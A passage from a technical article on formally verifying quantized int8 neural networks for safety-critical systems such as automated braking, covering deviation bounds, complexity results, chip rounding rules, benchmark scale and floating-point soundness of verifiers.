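| MNIST, convolutional | 99.0% | 15.0% | 13.9 | 12.6 |

On MNIST, the int8 network almost always agrees with the original, but the gap between its top two scores is large enough to prove this for only about one image in seven. Starting with 12 bits therefore takes less computation than starting with int8. Across the networks tested, starting at 8 bits took about 2.1 times as much computation as running int8 alone and about 4.3 times less than running the floating-point network.

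The 14% also gives a rough idea of how large realistic margins are. The average limit for this network was 1.85, so only about one test image in seven had a lead that large before any change to the pixels. For an MNIST network with two layers of 100 neurons, QEBVerif's interval had an average width of 2.14, which allows a deviation of at least 1.07 in one direction. The margin argument would then need a lead of more than 2.14. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but bounds of this size seem unlikely to support proofs for most images.

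A braking function has to meet its deadline on every input, so a car's hardware must be fast enough for the worst case, not just the average. In the worst case, an input passes through the 8-, 12- and 16-bit networks and then the floating-point one, for a total computation of 1,040, which is 1.8 times that of running the floating-point network from the start. If the hardware can run the floating-point network in time, the remaining benefit is lower average power consumption. The vehicle also has to store every version and needs hardware for each format.

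The guarantee refers to the idealized model, because the integer program treats the original network as a function on real numbers. The fallback runs the float model, which can choose a different class when two classes are almost tied. The quantized network in the analysis also keeps its sums and biases in floating point, so it is not a pure integer model. An int8 chip adds a rounded bias in a 32-bit accumulator and requantizes with an integer multiplier, and the limits d_c would need to allow for these extra errors before they applied to the chip.

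Agreement with the original network is also different from safety. If the original network steers into a collision, CoMPAQt will too. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen simulated 10,000 aircraft encounters with networks trained on ACAS Xu data. With plain int8 networks, the aircraft's path differed from that of the floating-point version by 72,104 feet on average. With CoMPAQt, at 9.76 effective bits, there was no difference. But in the encounter they show in detail, the int8 version also kept a safe distance.

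This faithfulness is useful when combined with a proof that the idealized model always chooses a safe class, because that proof then needs hardly any margin. It does not help with a network that outputs an acceleration, which has no classes to compare. The brake decision has two classes, and for any input that the int8 encoding can represent, the int8 score deviates from the idealized score by at most 0.0067. If the int8 score is two steps (0.0078) or more, the idealized model would therefore brake as well. But the output encoding clamps all negative scores to 0, so no int8 score is enough to prove that the idealized model would not brake, and every decision not to brake would trigger a second run. To avoid this, the converter would have to leave room for negative scores.

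For devices that cannot store high-precision versions, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen train several networks for the same task and quantize them all to low precision. The ensemble returns the first answer whose lead is large enough, or the first network's answer with a warning if none is. On the Credit data, an ensemble of four int8 networks, at 8.37 effective bits, produced an answer with a large enough lead on 99.97% of test inputs, compared with 94.83% for the first network alone. However, each network's answer is guaranteed to match only that network's own floating-point original. A safety proof about the first network does not cover the others, so the engineers would have to verify every member of the ensemble.

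## Which route scales, and why

Deviation bounds take little compute but are often too wide to use. The alternative is to verify the integer network directly, which papers on quantized networks often call harder than verifying its idealized model. This claim rests partly on a theorem and partly on experience with tools. The theorem matters very little for int8, but the difficulty seen with tools has a good explanation.

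### Two conditions behind the hardness theorem

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the effort to solve them grows with the size of the input. NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, such as whether some input makes a network violate its requirement. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it also includes harder problems.

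Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as anything in PSPACE. They started from a problem known to be PSPACE-complete, deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. Such a formula puts "for every" or "there exists" in front of each true-or-false variable. A tiny example is

for every a there exists a b such that a and b differ

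The formula is true, because b can always be the opposite of a. It can be turned into a question about a network whose neurons hold two bits, one for each possible value of a. One part of the network always outputs 01, the values of a in the two cases. Another part passes on a two-bit input B, which lists the values of b for a = 0 and a = 1, in that order. The condition on the outputs requires the two numbers to differ in both bits, and only B = 10 meets it. An input that meets the condition is a complete strategy for choosing b, so the formula is true exactly when such an input exists.

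With k variables under "for every" there are 2^k cases, and each neuron needs 2^k bits, but the network needs only 2k + 4 neurons at most for each variable. These neurons prepare the bit patterns by adding a number to a shifted copy of itself. For example, if b has to take the same value in all four cases of a larger formula, the network starts from a single bit and turns 1000 into 1100 and then into 1111. Henzinger and colleagues' integer networks use the same shift operation for rounding.

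This construction needs two things that an int8 network in a car does not have. The bit width must be part of the problem, written in binary, and the neurons must be wide enough to hold many cases. For k = 30, every neuron has more than a billion bits, yet the network's description gives this width in 31 binary digits. An 8-bit neuron has room for only eight cases, enough for three variables under "for every". Writing out a formula with three such variables as eight ordinary copies, one per case, gives a problem in NP.

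The construction also needs a requirement that combines the output numbers bit by bit, whereas a score above 0 is a linear requirement. Henzinger and colleagues show how to express linear inequalities in their logic, using an extra output neuron that shifts away everything except the sign bit. But they note that the logic is strictly more expressive than the specifications most common in practice.

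Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer examined these conditions separately in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*.

| Arithmetic | Linear requirement | Bit-by-bit requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | NP-complete | – |
| Number format fixed in advance | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point, bit width given as a binary number | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
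| Floating-point, widths given as binary numbers | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact class unknown |

With a fixed format, the problem is in NP because a violating input can serve as the certificate, and running the network once checks it. In exact arithmetic, the usual certificate is a list of which ReLU neurons pass on their sum, and a linear program then finds the input. The problem remains NP-hard with rounding. The hardness proof builds logical formulas out of neurons such as ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 only if both x and y are 1. Up to sign, these neurons need only 0, 1/2 and 1 as parameters, which any reasonable format can represent exactly.

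In their introduction, Alsmann and colleagues attribute the jump to PSPACE to the specification language and not to quantization, but in their results the complexity rises only when the requirement is bit-by-bit and the bit width is part of the input. The least secure entry in the table is probably the linear one with a variable width. Its short proof borrows a bound on the length of solutions from exact linear programming, although the network rounds, and it assumes that the weights can be converted in polynomial time. The int8 case does not depend on this entry.

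Verifying a linear requirement is therefore NP-complete for int8, just as it is for the idealized model. At a fixed 8 bits, the theorem of Henzinger and colleagues cannot be part of the reason tools for quantized networks lag behind, as they thought it was. But Alsmann and colleagues go too far when they conclude that verifying quantized networks is feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with existing real-valued solvers. Any NP-complete problem can be translated into any other, but the translation may be much larger than the original. For instance, a single addition in a linear constraint becomes 32 adder stages when a SAT solver has to handle a 32-bit accumulator.

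### What rounding does to the search

The practical gap between the two routes comes from the shape of the activation function. For a ReLU, a verifier first encloses both straight pieces in a slanted strip. If the resulting bound is too loose, it splits on the sign of the neuron's input sum, and the ReLU is exactly linear in each half.

An 8-bit neuron computes a step function with up to 256 levels. The table compares this function with ReLU, using the standard strip for ReLU and the strip that Debbas and colleagues derived for rounding with clamping. It gives each strip's maximum error, in output steps, before and after splitting at 0. The error after splitting is for the upper half, since both neurons output exactly 0 in the lower half.

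| Range of the sum, in output steps | ReLU: before, after | Rounded and clamped: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| −100 to 100 | 25, 0 | 25.2, 0.5 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.5, 0 | 0.71, 0.5 |

Splitting once on the sign always removes all of the ReLU's error. It removes 98% of the staircase's error for the wide range, but only 30% for the narrow one. Narrow ranges are typical of small input regions and of numbers with few bits, so splitting on the sign helps much less there. In both cases, half a step of error remains. To remove it, a solver has to decide which level of the staircase applies, which can take up to 101 cases instead of two for a sum between −100 and 100.

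The half steps matter when their combined effect on the score can use up the margin. Suppose 64 neurons feed the output with weights of average size 0.1, and one output step of each neuron is 1/64. The half steps can then shift the score by up to 64 · 0.1 · 0.5/64 = 0.05, which would use up the whole margin of the brake score. With steps of 1/256, the shift is at most 0.0125, and splitting on signs would be enough. A proof of this kind treats each rounding as an unknown small error, and for the integer model it is essentially a margin argument with the converter's rounded weights. The two routes are therefore more alike than they look, and the computationally heavy part of a bit-exact proof begins only where the margin is smaller than the accumulated half steps.

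Clamping partly helps the verifier by limiting how far interval bounds can grow. Consider a network in which every neuron adds up 100 inputs, half with weight 0.1 and half with weight −0.1. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, interval analysis bounds the first hidden layer between 0 and 5, the second between 0 and 25 and the third between 0 and 125. If the integer format clamps values at 4, all three layers stay between 0 and 4. Henzinger and colleagues relied on this effect when they chose plain intervals for their analysis. When they switched the interval analysis off, the number of MNIST instances they solved fell from 318 to 107 and the total running time rose from 7.9 hours to 126. The benefit is limited because an interval that covers the format's entire range gives no information about the neuron.

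An idealized model without clamps lacks this benefit. This is probably another reason why the deviation bounds of Debbas and colleagues reach hundreds at larger radii and hardly change with the number of bits, because the unclamped network contributes most of the width. Engineers could put the same clamps into the idealized model and leave out only the rounding. The model would remain piecewise linear, with three pieces per neuron instead of two.

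There is also some direct evidence that quantized networks are harder for tools to verify. In *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Huang and colleagues ran verification on four MNIST networks before and after int8 conversion. A larger share of images remained undecided for the quantized versions, and the paper concludes only that these might be harder to verify. The quantized versions resisted attacks less well than the real-valued ones at small radii but better at large radii.

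### An exact deviation bound has to describe both networks

The margin argument keeps the staircases out of the search only if the deviation bound doesn't have to be exact. An exact bound is the largest difference between the two networks' outputs over all inputs in the region. To find it, a solver has to encode both the integer network with all its staircases and the idealized network with all its ReLUs.

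For arbitrary pairs of networks, computing exact bounds on the deviation between the idealized model and the integer network is at least as hard as verifying the integer network alone. If the idealized model outputs 0 for every input, the deviation equals the integer network's score, so the exact lower bound on the deviation is the integer network's lowest score. Computing that lowest score is enough to verify the integer network.

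A converter produces an integer network that resembles the original neuron by neuron, and a solver can exploit that resemblance. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen added constraints that link each neuron to its counterpart, which tightened their bounds a great deal within the same time limit. But the optimization problem still contains the rounding steps, and it has roughly twice as many neurons because it includes both networks.

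Even with an exact error bound e, the engineers still have to show that the idealized model's score stays above e. This can fail for a safe integer network if the lowest score and the largest deviation occur at different inputs. For a single requirement, it therefore makes more sense to spend the same effort verifying the integer network directly. An exact bound can be worthwhile when there are many requirements on the same input region, because e stays the same for all of them, while a direct proof starts again each time. Debbas and colleagues compared only methods that make a single pass through the network, and they note that the exact stage of QEBVerif is more precise but much slower.

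### How fast a loose bound grows

A loose bound avoids the search, so what matters is its growth from layer to layer. Let L be the largest sum of absolute weights going into any neuron, and let δ be the new error that each layer adds through rounding. ReLU never enlarges a difference between two numbers. If the deviation before a layer is at most e, the deviation after it is therefore at most

L·e + δ

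If each layer adds an error of up to δ = 0.01 and multiplies the incoming error by up to L = 5, the bound is 0.01 after the first layer, then 0.06, 0.31 and 1.56. With L = 1, it is 0.04 after four layers. Real networks look more like the L = 5 case. In MNIST tests of QEBVerif's interval variant, each additional hidden layer of 100 neurons multiplied the average width of the bound by almost seven. With the symbolic variant, the factor was about two or less, but the margin does not grow as the bound widens.

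Whether a bound of this size is small enough therefore depends on what the network is for. In an image classifier, the top score must exceed the next highest by more than twice the bound, which leaves little room. In a controller, the tolerance depends on the vehicle and can be generous, as in the cruise control proof by Teuber and colleagues. Even there, the bottleneck was probably the error analysis, not the proof about the idealized model.

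### The largest networks so far

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools that began in 2020, is the best guide to the current scale of verification for idealized models. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes 3,618 tasks on 553 networks. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organizers checked counterexamples by running the network in floating point, and they did not penalize a tool if the output missed the violation by at most 0.0001. This tolerance is small compared with the int8 brake layer's deviation of 0.0037.

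Ten of the thirteen tools ran on a graphics processor. The winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds through the network and splits the problem into cases by the signs of neurons' inputs, solving many cases in parallel. These methods are now fairly mature. Second place went to a tool built in two months with an AI coding assistant.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Tasks | Average time limit |
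|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photo classification | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 20 min |
| Generated pictures of a vehicle ahead | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 17 min |
| CIFAR-100, small photos | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| Traffic signs, weights of ±1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 8 min |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
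| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 min |

These are the sizes of the tasks, and a network can be on the list even if no tool has proved anything about it. The evidence is firmer for CIFAR-100. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed that benchmark, removed images as too easy if a single pass of bound propagation could prove their robustness. So one pass is enough to prove robustness for some images on networks with about 20 layers and millions of parameters.

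Parameter count is also an unreliable guide to how hard a network is to verify. The networks in the second row generate a camera image of a vehicle at a given distance, then estimate the distance from that image. They have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, so a verifier can make progress by splitting the input region. Some of the VGG-16 tasks change only one pixel. The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of their test images correctly. Their attention layers multiply two varying quantities, and these products are harder to bound than ReLUs.

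The competition's overview of benchmarks lists no int8 network. The closest are the traffic-sign classifiers, which use weights of ±1 and replace most activations by their sign. Results for integer models and for deviation bounds come from separate papers:

| Route | Network | Parameters | Result | Number format | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer model, SMT (Henzinger and colleagues) | 784-64-32-10 | 52,650 | robustness at radius 2 decided for 94 of 99 images | 6 bits | median 5 s over all radii |
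| Integer model, ILP with bounds (Huang and colleagues) | 784-512-512-10 | about 670,000 | robustness at radius 4 proved for 88% of images | int8 | at most 30 min per image |
| Idealized model with error, closed loop (Teuber and colleagues) | 256 ReLU neurons | over 12,000 | cruise control safe for unlimited time | error up to 1.0 | 9.3 min |
| Deviation bound only (Zhang and colleagues) | 784-512-512-10 | about 670,000 | average width 2.39 at radius 3 | 8 bits | one pass |
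| Deviation bound only (Zhang and colleagues) | four hidden layers of 1,024 | about 4 million | average width 6.20 at radius 3 | 8 bits | one pass |
| Deviation bound only (Debbas and colleagues) | ACAS Xu | 13,000 | average width 1.4 at radius 3 | 6 to 10 bits | 0.09 s |
| Idealized model only (Ladner and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | robustness provable for some images | none | one pass |

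The deviation route covers networks with more parameters, but its last step hasn't been done for the big ones. The width of a deviation bound doesn't prove safety by itself, and no row combines a proof about an idealized image classifier with a deviation bound that fits inside its margin. The 784-512-512-10 network allows a rough comparison because it appears on both routes, though with different weights and slightly different radii. Huang and colleagues proved robustness outright for 88% of images. On the deviation route, the width is 2.39, so the margin argument would need the right class to lead by about 2.4 throughout the region, assuming the other outputs deviate as much as the predicted one.

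For image classifiers of this size, directly verifying the integer model therefore seems better, if the method tries bounds first and uses an exact solver only for the remaining cases. For small controllers, the idealized model with error bounds is better, because only that route has proofs about the moving vehicle. Neither route comes close to verifying a camera network in a production car. The integer results also come from handwritten digits, and the 88% falls to 16% when the radius doubles.

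### Training networks that are easy to verify

All of this assumes the trained network is fixed. Engineers who can influence training can also train the network so that a bound requiring very little compute is already tight enough.

Interval arithmetic bounds the integer network's output with little computation. In the int8 brake layer, the shifted input U lies between 64 and 128, and V lies between 0 and 96. Their midpoints are 96 and 48, and they vary by up to 32 and 48 on either side. The sum 127U − 73V then has the midpoint 127·96 − 73·48 = 8688 and varies by up to 127·32 + 73·48 = 7568, so it lies between 1120 and 16,256. Requantization multiplies both ends by the same factor and rounds them to 12 and 179.

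Interval propagation can verify the integer model directly, with its exact rounding rule. Rounding and clamping never reverse the order of two numbers, so applying them to both ends of an interval gives a valid interval for the result. A pass takes about as much computation as running the network twice, at any bit width. In deep networks the intervals become too wide because they ignore the dependence between neurons, and larger weights make this worse.

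Training can reduce this loss. Besides rewarding the right answer on each training example, the training objective includes the worst score in the interval around it. In the brake layer, the lower end of the exact score is 0.5·w1 + 0.75·w2, where w1 = 0.7 and w2 = −0.4. Raising w1 by 0.01 raises the lower end by 0.005, and raising w2 by 0.01 raises it by 0.0075, so training pushes harder on w2. If w2 reached 0, the lowest score would be 0.35 instead of 0.05, and the proof would be easy. But the car would then ignore evidence that an object is only a bridge, and brake for it. Such training usually makes the network easier to verify but often less accurate, so the ordinary training objective has to be kept alongside the worst-case one.

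Researchers first used interval-bound training for real-valued networks. *Quantization-Aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) extended it to integer networks. Its intervals follow the quantized network's rounding and clamping, so training optimizes the same bound that a verifier later computes for the integer model. The paper also presents a complete verifier that runs entirely on a GPU, whereas the SMT and integer-programming tools run on CPUs. Completeness is possible in principle because the inputs are integers. If an interval is too wide, the verifier can split the input region, and repeated splitting ends at single inputs, where the interval pass just runs the network. With hundreds of pixels, this is practical only if few splits are needed, which the training is meant to ensure.

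Verification of idealized models also scales partly because of how the networks were trained. The CIFAR-100 networks in VNN-COMP were trained with the same kind of bound propagation that later verifies them, and the training objective of one of the two vision transformers included an interval bound. Comparing such a network with an integer network trained only for accuracy therefore shows little about the effect of rounding.

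Certified training should also help the margin argument, since it tends to enlarge the margin and keep the weights small. If L, the largest sum of absolute weights, dropped from 5 to 2 with δ still at 0.01, the deviation bound after four layers would fall from 1.56 to 0.15.

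## What each proof assumes about the machine that runs the network

Every proof so far is about a written description of the network's arithmetic, but the car runs a compiled program on a chip. Whether a proof applies to the car depends on how well the description agrees with what the program computes, and the two routes need different kinds of agreement.

For the route through the idealized model, four things have to be true:

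1. Rounding errors inside the verifier have not spoiled its proof that the idealized model keeps the margin.
2. The deviation bound allows for the rounding and clamping that the chip performs.
3. The bound covers the whole input region on which the verifier proved the margin.
4. The bound comes from a proof and not from measurements on sample inputs.

The direct route requires the integer arithmetic in the solver's formula to match the chip's arithmetic exactly in every layer, for every input in the region. The idealized route only requires the total error to stay within e, so the chip may round in an unexpected way without invalidating the proof. The direct route also needs a solver that gives correct answers, but a bit-vector solver at least does not round.

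Measurements cannot replace a proven bound because the worst input is rare. Suppose each of 784 pixels can raise or lower the deviation by at most c. The worst picture changes it by 784c, but a random picture typically changes it by only about 16c, because most of the pixels' effects cancel.

The region matters because the chip clamps inputs that fall outside the encoding's range. Suppose the calibration data for the brake network never contained an x1 above 0.9, so the converter chose an encoding that ends at 0.9. At x1 = 1.00 the chip computes with 0.9, which lowers the score by 0.07. A bound derived only for inputs up to 0.9 would not cover this error, which is larger than the margin of 0.05.

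### Verifiers make rounding errors too

Most verifiers for idealized models model the network in exact arithmetic but do their own calculations in floating point. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks that exploit this mismatch through the tolerance of the MILP solver inside a complete verifier. Certain trigger inputs make such a network misbehave, yet the verifier reports that it is robust.

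Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that a tiny rounding error can lead a complete verifier to falsely certify an ordinary trained network as robust. They searched for inputs whose distance from a change of class is almost exactly the certified distance, where a complete verifier leaves no slack for rounding error. They also constructed networks that mislead an incomplete verifier. They concluded that a reliable verification system has to model all floating-point computations, in both the network and the verifier, accurately or conservatively.

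The standard remedy for the verifier's half of the problem is to round every computed lower bound down and every computed upper bound up, so that rounding error can only make the interval too wide. Verifiers that round this way do not have the weakness that Zombori and colleagues exploited.

Another option is for the verifier to write out a proof of its result for a separate, simpler program to check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marabou does this. Marabou's checker itself uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have written another in Imandra, a language that lets them prove the checker correct and compute precisely, but it runs more slowly.

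For int8 networks, this is probably the easiest of the four conditions to meet. The brake layer's deviation of 0.0037 is thousands of times larger than a solver tolerance of 10^(−6), so engineers can require a margin slightly larger than e with almost no drawback. Large constants can magnify the tolerance, so the extra margin alone is not a proof, but outward rounding or a checked proof can provide the missing guarantee.

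### One sum, several 8-bit results

The chip's rounding rule is harder to pin down. Take the brake layer with scales that are powers of two, as most of the bit-exact tools require. In steps of 1/128, the weights 0.7 and −0.4 become 90 and −51. With the same input and output scales as before, requantization divides the sum by 64. At x1 = 0.50 and x2 = 0.75, the sum is

90·64 − 51·96 = 864

and 864/64 is 13.5, exactly halfway between two integers. At x2 = 0.25 the sum is 4128, which gives 64.5. Three common rounding rules give these outputs, before the chip adds the zero point:

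| Inputs | Scaled sum | Round down | Nearest, ties to even | Nearest, ties away from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0.50, x2 = 0.75 | 13.5 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| x1 = 0.50, x2 = 0.25 | 64.5 | 64 | 64 | 65 |

No two of the rounding rules agree on both inputs, and the difference can determine whether the network meets a requirement. The lowest sum in the region is 864, so the lowest output is 13 or 14, depending on the rule. If the engineers require a score above 0.052, an output of 14 (0.0547) meets the requirement and an output of 13 (0.0508) does not. A direct proof that assumes rounding to nearest would be valid under that assumption, but its conclusion would be false for a chip that rounds down.

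Rounding twice instead of once also changes results. In the original int8 layer, with weights 127 and −73, no scaled sum falls exactly halfway between integers. At x1 = 65/128 and x2 = 0.50, the sum is 3583 and the scaled sum is 39.498, which rounds to 39. But if the chip first multiplies by M0, about 0.7055, it gets 2527.85, which rounds to 2528. Shifting by six bits then divides by 64 and gives 39.5, a tie that the exact calculation doesn't have, and this rounds to 40.

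Some of these mismatches are easier to find by testing than others. If the remainders of the sums are spread evenly, rounding down and rounding to nearest disagree on about half of the inputs to a neuron. The two tie rules disagree on about one input in 128, and the one-step and two-step versions of the int8 layer disagree on about one in 127. A short comparison of final outputs would expose the first mismatch but could easily miss the other two, especially if later layers round the difference away.

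A deviation bound can be wrong for the same reason. The bound of 0.0037 for the int8 brake layer assumes rounding to nearest. At x1 = 0.75 and x2 = 0.375, the scaled sum is 95.77. Rounding to nearest gives 96, which represents 0.375, the same as the idealized score. Rounding down gives 95, which represents 0.3711. The deviation is then 0.0039, which exceeds the bound.

Allowing an error of a whole output step instead of half a step fixes this here. The bound becomes 0.0057, which covers every rule discussed above and is still far below the margin of 0.05, so one proof works for several chips. The same allowance is a bigger problem in a deep network, because doubling the error that each layer adds also doubles the final bound, and the bounds for image classifiers were already too wide for most margins.

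A direct proof can include the same tolerance. The formula can allow any integer within one step of the scaled sum instead of fixing one rounding rule. In the int8 brake layer, the scaled sum is always at least 12.35, so every allowed output is at least 12 and the car brakes. The proof is no longer bit-exact and may fail for a property that holds on the real chip, but the engineers need to know much less about the chip.

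### The implementation gap

The verified network and the deployed one may differ in more than rounding. Cordeiro and colleagues call the general problem the *implementation gap*. Most verifiers read a network from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format, so their proofs are about the network in that file. Nothing translates the ONNX network back into the original implementation, yet most publications implicitly assume that the guarantee extends to that implementation.

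The file also does not fully specify the computation. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the ONNX documentation gives no proper mathematical definition of a convolution and refers readers to other libraries for details of several operators. It does not fix the order of operations either. A runtime, the software that executes the network, may choose among several convolution algorithms depending on the load, and some runtimes merge layers to save time. A working group is drafting a stricter ONNX profile for safety-related systems.

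Cordeiro and colleagues cite measurements from other studies. Repeating the same training run on different platforms changed accuracy by 2.9%. Across a whole image recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing, the difference was 6%. Neither figure isolates the effect of rounding at run time, but they indicate how much the surrounding system can matter.

They expect integer arithmetic to remove some of these problems, including the dependence on the order of additions. Several others remain in an int8 network.

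When a converter gives each output channel its own weight scale, each channel also gets its own requantization factor. Suppose the largest weight is 0.7 in one channel and 0.07 in another. The second channel's factor is then ten times smaller, so an encoding that applies the first factor to both channels would make the second channel's outputs ten times too large.

A runtime that fuses two operators may skip the rounding between them. Suppose two branches of a network each contribute 0.4 of an output step. If the chip rounds each branch before adding, the result is 0, but if it adds first, the sum of 0.8 rounds to 1. The network file may describe one version while the chip runs the other.

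*Accumulator overflow.* A 32-bit accumulator is large enough for ordinary layers, but a fast routine may first add a few products in a signed 16-bit register, which holds at most 32,767. Two products of the maximum size, 127·255, sum to 64,770. A register that wraps around would store −766, and one that saturates (stops at its limit) would store 32,767. A formula with unbounded integers gives the wrong value in both cases. The encoding has to include the actual register widths, unless someone proves that no partial sum overflows.

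*Layers left in floating point.* An int8 network often begins and ends in floating point, and an operator without an int8 version may run in floating point in the middle. Rounding from floating point to int8 can magnify a tiny difference. Suppose the sensor software delivers x1 = 0.50390625, which is 64.5 input steps and rounds up to 65. The next smaller 32-bit floating-point number, about 0.50390619, rounds to 64. The two readings differ by 0.00000006, but their encoded values differ by 1/128, or about 0.0078, which changes the score by 0.0055.

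When a sensor reading could be converted to either of two integers, the idealized route has to include the difference in e. A direct proof that starts at the integer inputs doesn't cover the conversion. This omission is harmless if the property holds for both integers, but a proof about particular sensor readings has to include the conversion.

### Sound for the model, wrong for the deployment

A verifier for floating-point networks is *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the network's output in exact arithmetic, and *practically sound* if they contain whatever the deployed program computes. Szász and colleagues, who draw this distinction, proved that the methods verifiers use to guarantee theoretical soundness, such as interval analysis with outward rounding, do not guarantee practical soundness.

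A proof about an idealized model may not hold for the deployed program. Suppose a network's score is 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, and the car brakes if the score is above 0. A verifier that first cancels the two large numbers gets the exact interval [1, 1]. But a deployed program that adds from left to right in double precision outputs 0, so the car does not brake, even though the verifier's result is correct for the idealized model.

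If the verifier had followed the program's order, outward rounding would have given an interval from 2^53 to 2^53 + 2 after the first addition and a final interval from 0 to 2, which contains the deployed result. A verifier can therefore bound the deployed result correctly if it uses the program's order or allows for every possible order. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is computationally much harder to achieve. One reason is that ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, counting every grouping.

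Their experiments used networks built to exploit such differences. Part of each network is inactive in the arithmetic the verifier assumes. It activates only under a particular order or precision of operations in the deployment environment, and then changes the network's classification. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. This matters most when a supplier or an attacker could have tampered with the weights, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a detector.

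This attack does not work on integer sums because, without overflow, the grouping of the terms does not affect the result. A verifier of the integer model can therefore add the terms in any order.

An integer sum can also depend on the order of addition if the register saturates on overflow. In a saturating 16-bit register, 32,385 + 32,385 − 32,385 gives 382 if the chip adds the first two numbers first, because their sum is capped at 32,767. If it subtracts first, the result is 32,385. A register that wraps around gives the same result in every order, even if a partial sum overflows.

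An int8 network may still be open to a related attack. A sum that scales to 64.5 rounds to 64 under one tie rule and 65 under another, so a neuron's output could in principle depend on which rule the chip uses, and later layers could amplify the difference. A direct proof would catch the resulting behaviour only if it encodes the chip's own rule. A deviation bound that allows a full step for each rounding would also remain valid, because it has to include the amplified error, but the verifier would then fail to find enough margin.

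### Certificates that include floating-point rounding

The parts of a network that remain in floating point need their own error bound. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) adds one to a certificate that takes milliseconds to check. The certificate uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly the top class's lead over a rival can change as the input moves. If the lead is 2.0 and L is 5, moving the input by 0.3 reduces the lead by at most 1.5, so the class cannot change.

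This method overestimates how sensitive a network is, but the overestimate does not always cover the rounding errors. Murray tested a certifier that other researchers had formally verified for exact arithmetic. For each of three image classifiers, he found pairs of inputs that the floating-point network classified differently, although the certifier had declared one of them robust at that distance. These distances were between about 4·10^(−8) and 2·10^(−6), far below the standard distances of 0.141 to 0.3, at which a search around ordinary test images found no false certificate.

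The results changed when Murray altered the weights so that large numbers cancelled in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors behind. The altered MNIST network was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier assumes exact arithmetic, so it could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals. It still declared 9,549 MNIST test images robust at a distance of 0.3, but for 24 of them the search found a nearby image that received a different class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 370 certificates were false.

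Murray's repair has the same structure as the margin argument. The floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. He therefore keeps L for the idealized model and bounds the deviation separately. Suppose the floating-point lead at the test image is 2.0, the deviation there is at most 0.1, and the deviation anywhere within a distance of 0.3 is at most 0.15. Then:

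- the exact lead at the test image is at least 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9;
- the exact lead at any nearby image is at least 1.9 − 5·0.3 = 0.4;
- the floating-point lead there is at least 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25.

Since this is above 0, the class stays the same. Murray's error bound holds for any order of additions, so it covers the effects of addition order in Szász and colleagues' constructions. The bound assumes that every operation rounds to nearest in a stated format and that nothing overflows. The method checks for overflow layer by layer, using the deviation already proved for the previous layer.

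In a refined version, Murray runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic at the test image, measures how far the 32-bit result is from the 64-bit one, and adds a proven bound on the 64-bit error. Measurement is sound here because it concerns a single input. He still needs a proof for the surrounding images, though the 64-bit run provides tighter limits on the size of the numbers in each layer. The table shows the share of test inputs certified as robust.

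| Data | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit, worst-case bounds | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes of characters | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

The 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network but loses little, so network size does not explain the drop on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, and the CIFAR-10 inputs are about 200 times larger than the perturbation, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. ERAN, an established verifier that also accounts for floating-point rounding, verified at most 0.02% of test images on four of five image networks in its 32-bit setting. Murray attributes ERAN's losses to adding a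 rounding error for every product, which compounds through the width and depth of the network.

In 16-bit floating point, both methods certified nothing. The error bound for a sum grows with the number of products, and for the 3,072 inputs of CIFAR-10 it exceeds the size of the sum. Int8 avoids this growth because the sum is exact and each neuron rounds only at requantization. That rounding is much coarser than a 32-bit floating-point rounding, but its error doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

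Murray checked the mathematics with Rocq, a program that checks proofs, but the certifier is a separate Python program without such a proof. He ran the networks one operation at a time on a CPU and avoided TensorFlow because its 32-bit routines replace extremely small numbers with 0. The theory does not yet cover fused operators, hardware-specific routines or reduced-precision accelerators. A car's chip may use all three, so these certificates cannot be applied directly to the floating-point parts of an int8 pipeline.

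### Checking the program itself

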